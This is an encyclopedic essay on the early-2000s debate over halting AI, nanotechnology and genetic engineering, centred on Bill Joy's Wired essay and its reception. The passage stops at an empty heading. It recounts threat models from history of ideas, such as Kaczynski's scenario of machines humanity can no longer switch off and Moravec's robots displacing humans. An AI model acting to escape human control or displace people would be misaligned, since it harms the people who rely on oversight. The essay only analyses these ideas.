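# The relinquishment debate of the early 2000s: the case for halting AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and the replies

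## How the debate began

The relinquishment debate was a dispute of the early 2000s over whether scientists and engineers should give up certain lines of research because the results could lead to human extinction. Its name comes from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) proposed limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them, which he called relinquishment. He was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and he treated artificial intelligence as part of robotics.

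The debate was about whether some technologies are so dangerous that people should not develop them at all, whatever good they might also do. Supporters of a halt also had to show that rival companies and countries could be kept to it, and that it would make the world safer.

### Machines that copy themselves

Joy's fear centered on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, as he put it, but one robot can become many. A self-replicating thing makes a copy of itself out of the materials around it, and then the copy does the same. If the number doubles each round, a single original becomes about a thousand after ten rounds, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. Bacteria grow this way until they run out of food.

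The most alarming replicators in the debate were hypothetical, and they came from nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler had introduced them to a wide public in 1986 in *Engines Of Creation*, which divided technology into two styles. The old style, from the flint axe to the silicon chip, handled atoms in bulk; even a transistor of the 1980s held trillions of them. The proposed new style, molecular nanotechnology, would use programmable molecular machines to build products by handling atoms and molecules one by one. Drexler later co-wrote a popular account of it. The first chapter, Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, describes an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, a million times smaller than usual and working a million times faster. The fine powders and coatings that companies already sell as nanomaterials contain very small particles, but those particles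 don't build anything.

Drexler's best evidence that such machines are possible was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It builds each protein by following instructions from a strand of RNA, so nature already has a programmable machine at the molecular scale. Biologists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes back. But in 1986 nobody could design a large protein from scratch and be sure how it would fold. Drexler thought engineers could avoid this difficulty by designing proteins whose folding was easy to predict, which is a different problem from predicting how natural proteins fold.

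His central idea, the assembler, generalises the ribosome. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the subject, likens it to an industrial robot that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen place and time, one controlled reaction after another, until it had built a large object. A ribosome makes only proteins, but an assembler could make many kinds of structure, including another assembler. This ability to copy itself made the assembler attractive, because after the first one the rest would cost very little, but it also made it dangerous.

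Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. This danger is known as "gray goo", though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. He wanted the phrase to convey that a replicator could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, suggests "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole environment, as the more proper term. Scientists disagreed about whether such replicators are chemically possible.

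### The hotel bar

Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and come away optimistic about nanotechnology. In October 1989 he told the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software for most of a decade.

In the autumn of 1998 he spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. By his own account he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind and now wrote about the future. He and Searle resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that technical progress would speed up and that humans would become robots or fuse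 with them; Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. (Searle could have been right about consciousness without giving Joy much comfort. A machine need not be conscious to displace people.)

Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It described a future in which people gain near immortality by merging with their machines, and Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the risks. The passage that troubled him most described a society that drifts into depending on machines it can no longer switch off. Readers learned only on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

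Around the same time, Joy found *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared the arrival of superior robots to the joining of North and South America, after which northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials. He expected robots to succeed humanity and was content with that.

The last influence on Joy came in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, circuits made of single molecules, had become practical. Joy had expected computers to improve more slowly from about 2010. He now expected that by 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. He reread *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

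Joy took most of his forecast from people who hoped it would come true. He, Kurzweil and Moravec broadly agreed on what was coming and roughly when, but disagreed about whether it was desirable. Their forecast was open to challenge, however, because most people who built intelligent machines for a living did not share it.

### Artificial intelligence in 2000

IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Moravec described his own field frankly in a talk at Stanford in April 2000, transcribed as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. In 1979 a research robot had taken about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. The robots of 2000 could run down hallways but got lost or stuck about once a day. Their computers carried out a billion instructions a second, which Moravec equated with a guppy's nervous system. His plan for the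 years before 2010 was a vacuum cleaner that could find its own way round a house.

Others were less hopeful than Moravec. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a kind of artificial evolution), pointed out at the same event that software had not followed Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. At a later conference Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, his reason was that he did not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Researchers with such doubts found it hard to take seriously a call to give up AI for fear of extinction. Even Joy admitted that in a career of designing software and processors he had never felt he was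 designing an intelligent machine.

### The reception

The essay nevertheless became news before most people could buy it. On Sunday 12 March, Garreau (2000) wrote in the Washington Post, in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, that the warning was striking because it came from a man who had invented much of the technology in question. Markoff (2000) made the same point in the New York Times the next day, when the issue went on sale, and noted that Joy had just written an optimistic cover article on digital technology for Fortune. Joy explained that the Fortune article dealt with the short term. According to the business notice *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, he appeared on NPR, Charlie Rose, CNN, Good Morning America, CNBC, Fox News and Canadian television in the five days from 13 March.

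Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), the magazine's letters page for July, reported that reactions arrived within hours from all over the world. It also cited a report in The Times of London that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Wired was praising its own cover story, and the comparison annoyed some people. In *Bill Joy*, a message to a mailing list for transhumanists (people who want everyone to be free to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death), Fehlinger (2000) asked when Joy had acquired Einstein's gravitas, though Fehlinger had not yet read the essay.

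Technologists were less enthusiastic about the essay than the press. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then on leave, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually arguing that the next generation was really different. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, in the British technology paper The Register, called the essay a landmark but expressed "considerable cynicism" about a robotic world in our lifetimes, citing the "relative failure of artificial intelligence". By 5 April, Chaudhry (2000) was reporting in *Valley to Bill Joy* that Silicon Valley was not impressed. John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, told her that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, thought relinquishment foolish because other countries might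 develop the technology anyway. Joy said that ordinary people seemed to get the point more easily than the industry did.

Some writers supported him. In a Los Angeles Times column, *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, Piller agreed with him and added the social critic Theodore Roszak's view that competing corporations were more likely than terrorists to let the technologies run out of control.

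### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 most of the main figures in the debate met at Stanford University for a free public symposium, "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" Its organiser was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Engelbart (2000) forwarded his announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The announcement described the books by Kurzweil and Moravec as "not the works of crackpots" and said their shocking scenarios deserved a serious hearing. Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and Holland were the main speakers. Merkle and Koza sat on the panel with Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, and Frank Drake, the astronomer who led the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

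*Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's report in the Integrity Papers, puts the crowd at 700 to 800, with an overflow. Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought machine intelligence impossible, so the speakers argued about when it would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

The sharpest exchange was between Joy and Merkle. Merkle said that before anyone gave up nanotechnology, researchers should find out whether it favours attack or defence, which would take more research. Joy asked him whether biological weapons favour attack or defence, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, by another attendee, calls this answer embarrassing, but a reader who had also been there thought it was honest. The reader recalled a show of hands in which about half the hall believed that nanotechnology favours attack, about a third that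 it favours defence, and more than two thirds that the matter needed study. The summary finds Joy's speech compelling but unclear about what form his restraint would take.

Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and every small improvement brings a benefit. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development, and the audience laughed. Half an hour later, according to the Integrity Papers, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive.

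### Chronology

- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- October 1989: Joy speaks at the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology.
- Autumn 1998: Joy meets Kurzweil and Searle at Telecosm.
- 1999: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec's *Robot* come out.
- 13 March 2000: The issue of Wired with Joy's essay goes on sale.
- 1 April 2000: Hofstadter holds the Stanford symposium.
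- May 2000: The transhumanist philosopher Max More replies with "Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future".
- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2001: John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid publish a reply that faults Joy for leaving out social factors.
- March 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks", on threats of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.
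- 2002: Michael Crichton publishes *Prey*, a novel about swarms of evolving nanorobots.
- January 2003: The ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, calls for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.
- 2003: The environmental writer Bill McKibben publishes *Enough*.
- September 2003: Joy leaves Sun.
- June 2004: Drexler and Chris Phoenix argue that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, as Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announces.
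- July 2004: Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report on nanotechnology.
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- October 2005: Kurzweil and Joy together protest in the New York Times against the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.
- March 2008: Wired looks back and finds that the three technologies have not reached the level that Joy's scenarios require.

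### Was it a movement?

The people who wanted to halt these technologies were a movement only in a loose sense. A movement usually has members, an organisation and a common demand, and they had none of these. Joy founded nothing. He said he planned to take part in a wider discussion, which he had begun at two Aspen Institute events, and to interest the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in the subject. When Wired interviewed him again in 2003, in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, he had left Sun and was at home in Colorado, still worried. By January 2005 he was going into venture capital, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Farber sent to his mailing list in *Silicon Valley Saga* (2005).

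The other critics had different concerns. The ETC Group objected to powders and coatings that companies were already selling, and asked for a halt until governments had rules for them. McKibben worried mainly about parents engineering their children. Neither position depended on gray goo being possible. Like Joy, though, both held that a society may refuse a technology in advance. The critics argued for this in one essay, several books and a few campaigns, but never formed a single movement. Their opponents were better organised. The Foresight Institute had been running conferences for a decade, and before the Stanford symposium its director, Christine Peterson, wrote to its friends, telling them to expect heavy press attendance and asking them to help keep the tone friendly.

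Joy wanted researchers to abandon the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with inspections to verify this. McKibben held that people in rich countries already have enough, and that remaking human beings would rob their lives of meaning. The ETC Group asked for a moratorium, a halt that would last until stated conditions were met. Moravec and More wanted to press ahead because they thought the technologies were both good and hard to stop. Kurzweil came to favour what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field continues. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he named differential technological development. Yudkowsky expected someone to build a superintelligence eventually, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual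 task, and thought the urgent job was to make the first one safe.

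## Bill Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy was not yet arguing for relinquishment on 2 October 1999, when he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him a member. The printed text, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), contains much of what made his Wired essay famous in spring 2000: computers a million times more powerful within thirty years, dangerous technologies in the hands of small groups, and several of the same science fiction plots. But in the talk he asked only for a discussion of what people want to become.

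### The argument step by step

The Wired essay is long and personal. Joy writes about his grandmother, Star Trek and a Woody Allen film, and he never sets out his reasoning in order. In its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can copy themselves, so one accident or one attack can spread far beyond the place where it began.
2. People who want to misuse them will need knowledge, but no rare materials and no large facilities. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do damage that once took a state.
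3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit and in competition with one another, so governments cannot shut the work away in national laboratories.
4. Each advance is small and sensible taken alone, but the advances add up to great danger, and no single one looks like the place to stop.
5. Once the knowledge is out, nobody can take it back.
6. The worst outcome is human extinction, so people cannot wait for a disaster and learn from it.
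7. What people stand to gain is not worth a serious chance of extinction.
8. Neither escape into space nor defensive shields would remove the danger.
9. Therefore people should limit the development of the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy knew about runaway copying from his 25 years of work on computer networks. Messages that set off more messages can multiply out of control, but at worst they bring down the network. Engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots would copy themselves in the physical world. Genetic engineering already relies on the cell's machinery to copy its designs. Joy also cited the biologist Stuart Kauffman on a protein fragment, only 32 amino acids long, that helps to make more of itself. This suggested that self-replication might be more common in chemistry than anyone had thought, and harder to control.

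Robots fit this part of the argument least well. Joy calls it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself, but he doesn't describe the step. A robot that builds robots would seem to need metals, chips and a lot of electricity, and it is hard to see how a small group could supply these without large facilities.

In the twentieth century, a country building a nuclear bomb needed raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons usually took large programmes. Joy thought that the new technologies would remove these obstacles and make knowledge enough, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. His model for the attacker was the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who goes mad after his family is murdered and releases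 a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. He also expected that attackers could aim nanotechnology at one region or at people with certain genes, and so would not have to be suicidal to use it.

Genetics fits this claim better than the other two fields, and Joy seems to have thought so too. Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* reports on a speech Joy gave at Harvard in May 2000, the day after the "I Love You" computer virus spread around the world. Joy told the audience that someone might soon release a self-propagating bomb just as easily. He named genetically engineered pathogens as the most immediate threat and mentioned intelligent robots only as a further possibility.

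Commercial development worried Joy because companies have an incentive to publicise the benefits of a technology but not its dangers. The ordinary legal remedy would be to make them pay for any harm they cause. Joy addressed this idea in a footnote quoting David Forrest, who had written on how to regulate nanotechnology. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for damage even when nobody was careless. But no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory no company should ever begin development. Forrest's analysis left only government regulation, which Joy did not find comforting.

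Joy's examples of small steps that went wrong are antibiotics and DDT. Doctors and farmers had good reasons to use them, but their use led to resistant bacteria and mosquitoes. He adds that the final step to disaster might be easy. The builders of the atomic bomb knew they were approaching a large and difficult test, but a breakthrough in self-replication could come as suddenly as the first cloned mammal did. People might therefore not notice when they pass the last point at which they could stop.

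Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, and not only products, because he worried about irreversibility. Ideas are harder to control than uranium because anyone can copy them, whereas uranium has to be mined and inspectors can count it. If a dangerous idea will spread as soon as somebody has it, the only safe time to act is before anybody has it. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it makes relinquishment much harder to carry out, because somebody has to recognise a dangerous idea before knowing what it is.

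Joy quickly rejects the two alternatives, leaving Earth and building shields. Some people had proposed that humanity leave as soon as possible, using probes that travel from star to star and copy themselves on the way. Joy asks who would be responsible for the majority who stayed behind, and he suspects that the danger would follow the emigrants. The plan also relies on self-replicating machines, which are among the dangers the emigrants would be fleeing. Joy compares shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had called a complete national defence nonsense. Clarke guessed that one might be possible in a century or so, but only with technology that would also produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy thinks the same of Drexler's proposed shield against rogue nanomachines, which might itself attack the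 biosphere it was meant to protect. He extends this verdict to genetics and robotics in only two sentences, although his argument depends heavily on it. Doctors have long built defences against disease, and Joy gives no particular reason why engineered diseases would defeat them.

Having rejected escape and shields, Joy calls relinquishment the only realistic alternative. This argument by elimination works only if the list of options is complete and relinquishment passes the test the others failed. Joy had dismissed the others as undesirable, unachievable or both, but relinquishment might be unachievable too. He more or less conceded this to Markoff in the week before the issue went on sale, when he said he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether his plan for enforcing a halt could work.

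Joy acknowledged that people would lose something. He expected genetic engineering to treat most diseases, and all three technologies together to lengthen life. His reply was partly about values. The French writer Jacques Attali had described four utopias that people have pursued: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy saw Kurzweil's hope of near immortality as a new version of eternity, and he thought fraternity, which Attali founds on altruism, might be a better thing to want. He also took from the Dalai Lama the view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. This may not persuade a reader with an incurable disease, but Joy's case doesn't depend entirely on it. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near as high as he feared, even very large benefits might not be worth it.

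### The case against artificial intelligence

Joy's worries about AI are mostly of another kind, although he doesn't separate them from the rest. The Register remarked at the time that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation from Kaczynski, when Joy's main concern was self-replication. That is a fair description of the whole essay, but the quotation also contains the essay's most detailed account of how AI might go wrong.

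Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Then either the machines make all their own decisions, or some people keep control of them.

If the machines decide for themselves, nobody can guess how they will behave, and humanity is at their mercy. Kaczynski thinks people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better. He does not think people would hand over power on purpose, or that the machines would seize it. Society would also become more complicated, until no human could understand the decisions that kept it running. By then people would depend on the machines so completely that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

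If people keep control, Kaczynski expects the average person to control a car or a home computer while a tiny elite controls the large systems. He thought this was already true in his own day, but the future elite would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else. A more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kindly one might look after people, find them wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski writes that these people might be happy, but they would not be free and would have the status of domestic animals.

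Joy found it hard to admit that he saw "some merit in the reasoning" of Kaczynski's passage. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane. Kaczynski had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He began handing friends Kurzweil's book, open at the passage, and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it.

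Joy uses Moravec's book in the same way. Moravec compares humans with South American marsupials to make a point about economics. The northern mammals had only slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems than the marsupials, yet displaced them within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what humans could pay, and people would die out. He thinks governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robot industries and using the money to support the human population. He also wants laws requiring the robots to be "nice". Joy calls the whole picture a textbook dystopia.

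Kurzweil hoped that people would avoid this fate by becoming machines, replacing their bodies bit by bit and eventually downloading their minds. Joy asked Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, about this idea because he respected Hillis's knowledge of science more than anyone else's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He had already said in Kurzweil's book that he was fond of his body but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

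Joy was not reassured, because he doubted that a downloaded person would still be the same person, or even human. He thought a robot's existence would probably be unlike ours in any sense we understand, and he did not think of such robots as our children. He offered this as an intuition, without an argument, so someone with Hillis's intuitions has little reason to change their mind. But their disagreement matters for the rest of the debate, because Joy thought humanity could be lost even if Kurzweil's plan worked perfectly and nobody died.

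All of these outcomes could happen without terrorists or laboratory accidents. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes requires only useful machines and people who prefer good decisions to bad ones. In his scenario of elite rule, the elite has perfect control of its machines. Moravec's robots outcompete humans, and ordinary factories could make them. The case against AI would therefore be no weaker if gray goo proved impossible.

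Joy designed his remedy for dangers other than a gradual dependence on machines. An inspector can search a laboratory for a forbidden microbe, but it is much less clear what an inspector would look for in a society that was slowly coming to depend on machines, since every new program would be useful and none would be a weapon. Joy never says which AI research should stop. One candidate would be the improvement of computer chips, because he thought the computing power available by 2030 would make an intelligent robot possible. He had designed three families of microprocessor, and he writes that he may have been making tools for building the technology that replaces our species. Yet he does not propose that chip designers stop. He says only that he would be morally obliged to give up his work on reliable software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he can imagine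 such a day.

Joy moves rather quickly from predicting more computing power to predicting intelligent robots. He treats the fragility of the software of his day as a reason to worry, because people who overestimate their design abilities will probably make mistakes with robots too. That fragility could equally suggest that intelligent robots were a long way off.

### How likely was extinction?

Joy cites two estimates of the risk of human extinction rather than making his own. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil thought we have "a better than even chance of making it through", though he added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy points out that neither estimate includes the many horrible outcomes that stop short of extinction.

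In a footnote he adds that Leslie's figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. It holds that we should be reluctant to believe that we live exceptionally early in human history. For example, if we are among the earliest 0.001 percent of all humans, then humanity must eventually produce at least 100,000 people for every one who has lived so far.

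For example, suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, and that you think the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you were a random member of the human race, your chance of being among the first 100 billion would be one in two if the total is 200 billion, and one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. Finding yourself among them should therefore shift your even odds to about 1,000 to one in favour of the smaller total. As Leslie says in a passage Joy quotes, the argument can only revise an estimate you already have. Joy had called the argument controversial in his Academy talk, but thought it supported the suspicion that we live at a uniquely dangerous time.

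These numbers are weak evidence. Joy does not say over what period Leslie's 30 percent applies, and a 30 percent risk over a decade is very different from the same risk over a thousand years. Leslie was also estimating the risk of extinction in general, so we can't infer from his figure how much safer we would be without genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. And Kurzweil may have counted a future of downloaded minds as making it through, whereas Joy would probably have counted it as a loss. Still, Kurzweil, a leading enthusiast, put the chance of survival no higher than "better than even" and wanted to go on anyway. That may have been enough for Joy, who asks whether we should proceed with great caution if extinction is a likely, "or even possible", result of what we are doing.

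### The Manhattan Project

Joy's main historical example is the building of the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began the work because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, and some of the physicists met and suggested that perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, saying that the United Nations, soon to be formed, ought to know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy finds this reason strange and thinks the project more likely continued out of momentum, because the first test, Trinity, was nearly ready.

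The physicists also went ahead despite a possible catastrophe. Edward Teller had calculated that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller later said he had been able to rule it out entirely. Joy leaves the reader to compare this with Leslie's 30 percent, which is a hundred thousand times as high. However, Leslie's figure is a philosopher's judgement, while the physicists were calculating the effect of a single explosion.

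After the war Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that countries hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy calls this a form of relinquishment. The American government turned the proposal into the Baruch Plan and took it to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. By 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

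Joy concluded that scientists can carry on with dangerous work after their reason for it has gone, simply because they are close to finishing, and that the opportunity to prevent an arms race may last only a year or two. He thought his own generation had it easier in one way, because it faced no enemy like Hitler and was racing only out of habit, desire and economic competition.

The Manhattan Project helps Joy's case less than he suggests. It was a single programme with one funder, and President Truman could have ended it with an order, yet the work continued. Nobody could give such an order to the world's biotechnology and software companies, and Joy himself says that the situation in 1945 was simpler. The history therefore supports his fear of momentum but gives little reason to hope that relinquishment would succeed.

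### How Joy would enforce a halt

Joy drew hope from the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. According to Joy, the Americans realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, including terrorists and hostile states, so the country would be safer if it never created them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. He hoped that countries would go on to abolish nuclear weapons, or at least cut them to about 100 worldwide, and so get into the habit of relinquishment.

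The American renunciation of germ warfare is a better precedent than the atomic bomb, because the United States had a selfish reason to stop whether or not its rivals did. The same reasoning could apply to a particular engineered virus that only an advanced laboratory can make for the first time. It applies less well to a whole technology such as genetic engineering, because a country that renounces it also gives up medicines and crops that its citizens want to buy, which is not true of germ warfare.

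Joy proposed that governments agree on treaties modelled on those for biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors would check compliance at physical sites and in cyberspace, since much of the work consists of information. Companies would have to open their research to inspection, and governments would make this bearable by giving them new forms of intellectual property protection. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and would blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered personally for it. The code was Joy's response to Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project veteran who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

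Joy acknowledges that relinquishment would be hard to verify, and says that the difficulty depends on how closely forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case because military and civilian uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics lack that separation. Inspection would have to be on an unprecedented scale, and Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

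AI would be about the hardest case under Joy's own rule, though he does not discuss this. A dangerous program and a harmless one are both text on a computer, and the same researcher might write both in the same week. The oath also fits AI badly. An engineer who has sworn not to build weapons would have no reason to refuse work on a program that makes good decisions, even though Kaczynski's story begins with such programs.

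### What Joy left open

Joy does not say where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable research. He wants to limit technologies that are "too dangerous" and "certain kinds of knowledge", but he gives no list and no test. He clearly did not want to ban all genetic engineering, since he thought that golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. The line therefore lies somewhere between golden rice and the White Plague, a range that covers most of biology. Without a clearer line, neither side could work out what relinquishment would mean giving up, and critics could attack it as a ban on everything.

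Joy also doesn't say who would decide. In the essay he writes that we could know what to relinquish if we could agree, as a species, on what we wanted, but he admits that we lack the collective wisdom to make this practical. At Harvard, as Castillo reported, he did not go as far as proposing a body to oversee technology. He suggested, however, that the law would have to distinguish more precisely between speech and weapons once computer code could be a weapon, and that Americans might have to amend their Constitution. By 2003 he told Wired that he didn't want the government to oversee technology at all. He said that centralised strategies don't work and that scientific communities would have to police themselves. This is hard to reconcile with treaties and inspectors, which are the business of governments.

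Joy also sets no time limit and, unlike the supporters of a moratorium, names no conditions that would end the halt. Relinquishment could mean giving up a line of research for ever, until someone invents a good defence, or until people are wiser. The length of the halt matters a great deal to anyone asked to give something up, especially a possible cure.

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Joy told Wired in 2003 that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. Soon after the essay came out, he published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post, and he wished more people had noticed it.

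### After the essay

Joy planned a book and wrote two versions. The first was a wake-up call, and he told Wired that by 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, people no longer needed one. The second set out what to do, but he held it back because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions. He stood by everything in the essay, though he wished online readers could tell more easily when he was quoting the Unabomber. He thought few of the criticisms were well considered. Markets kept funding the fields that worried him because, he said, markets "don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong.

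In the same interview, Joy still wanted an oath for scientists, and he thought international organisations should lead in promoting ethical research. Asked what would make scientists accept this, he answered "catastrophe". He was already angry at researchers who wanted to put pathogens' gene sequences on the internet, two years before he and Kurzweil protested together about the 1918 influenza virus.

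After that, Joy spent most of his time on other work. From 2005 to 2014 he was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where he worked on green technology, according to DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?* He and his colleagues listed "grand challenges" and looked for scientists who could solve them. One challenge was to make a better and safer battery, which led him to Ionic Materials, a company founded by a Tufts University engineering professor.

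In a 2017 interview for the technology magazine Backchannel, Steven Levy asked Joy whether AI was a threat to humanity. "Funny, I wrote about that a long time ago," Joy replied. He now thought the really dangerous nanotechnology was genetic, because it is compatible with our bodies and can therefore be contagious, and he called the gene-editing tool CRISPR almost shockingly powerful. He also saw "clearly ethical risks and danger in AI". But he did not know how to slow AI down, so he had decided to create things people need and leave prevention to others. He said he was better at inventing than at lobbying. He also spoke with some enthusiasm about AI that could simulate a whole city and predict its traffic.

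Joy has since given a talk at Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025. The subjects listed in the abstract, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, include the future of AI computing, climate change and some thoughts on managing technology. The abstract does not mention extinction. The biography there describes him as the author of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and an investor in and unpaid adviser to an AI company.

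## The argument that humanity already has enough

Joy's case rested mostly on danger. He would have lost most of his reasons for stopping if engineers could have proved that engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots would never hurt anyone. Bill McKibben shared many of Joy's fears, but he would have kept most of his objections even with such proof, because he was at least as worried that the technologies would work. McKibben had written one of the first popular books on global warming, *The End of Nature*, in 1989. In April 2003 he published *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*, which Joy called a must-read for anyone who cares about the future.

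### A point past which everything is different

In a 2003 Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough*, McKibben said he had always been interested in "threshold issues", which are so large that everything changes once people pass a certain point. He counted nuclear weapons as the first, climate change as the second, and whether to make heritable genetic changes to people as the next. He accepted most existing technology. According to *Germline Warfare*, The Nation's review of his book, he would neither withdraw antibiotics nor smash computers.

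McKibben thought that people find meaning by struggling against their limits, and above all by facing death. He liked to illustrate this with running. *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy* (McKibben, 2003), an article for The Guardian, describes a marathon he ran in Ottawa. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and twenty minutes, about the best he could hope for. Around mile 23 he realised that training alone wouldn't get him to the end, and the race became more a mental test than a physical one. If his parents had bought him better muscles before he was born, he would have run faster, but on his view the result would have been partly theirs, and he could never have known which part.

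People have been removing effort from their lives since they first tamed horses, so McKibben had to explain why they should stop now. He acknowledged this history, and even thought that meaning had been in decline almost since civilisation began. His answer was partly that technological change was about to accelerate sharply. The Texas Observer's reviewer, in *The End of Genetic Innocence*, found this irritating, since every generation has believed that it lives at a special moment. McKibben's better answer, which doesn't depend on the pace of change, was that earlier inventions altered what people could do, whereas inherited genetic changes would alter the people themselves, including descendants who had no say in it.

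### Engineering children

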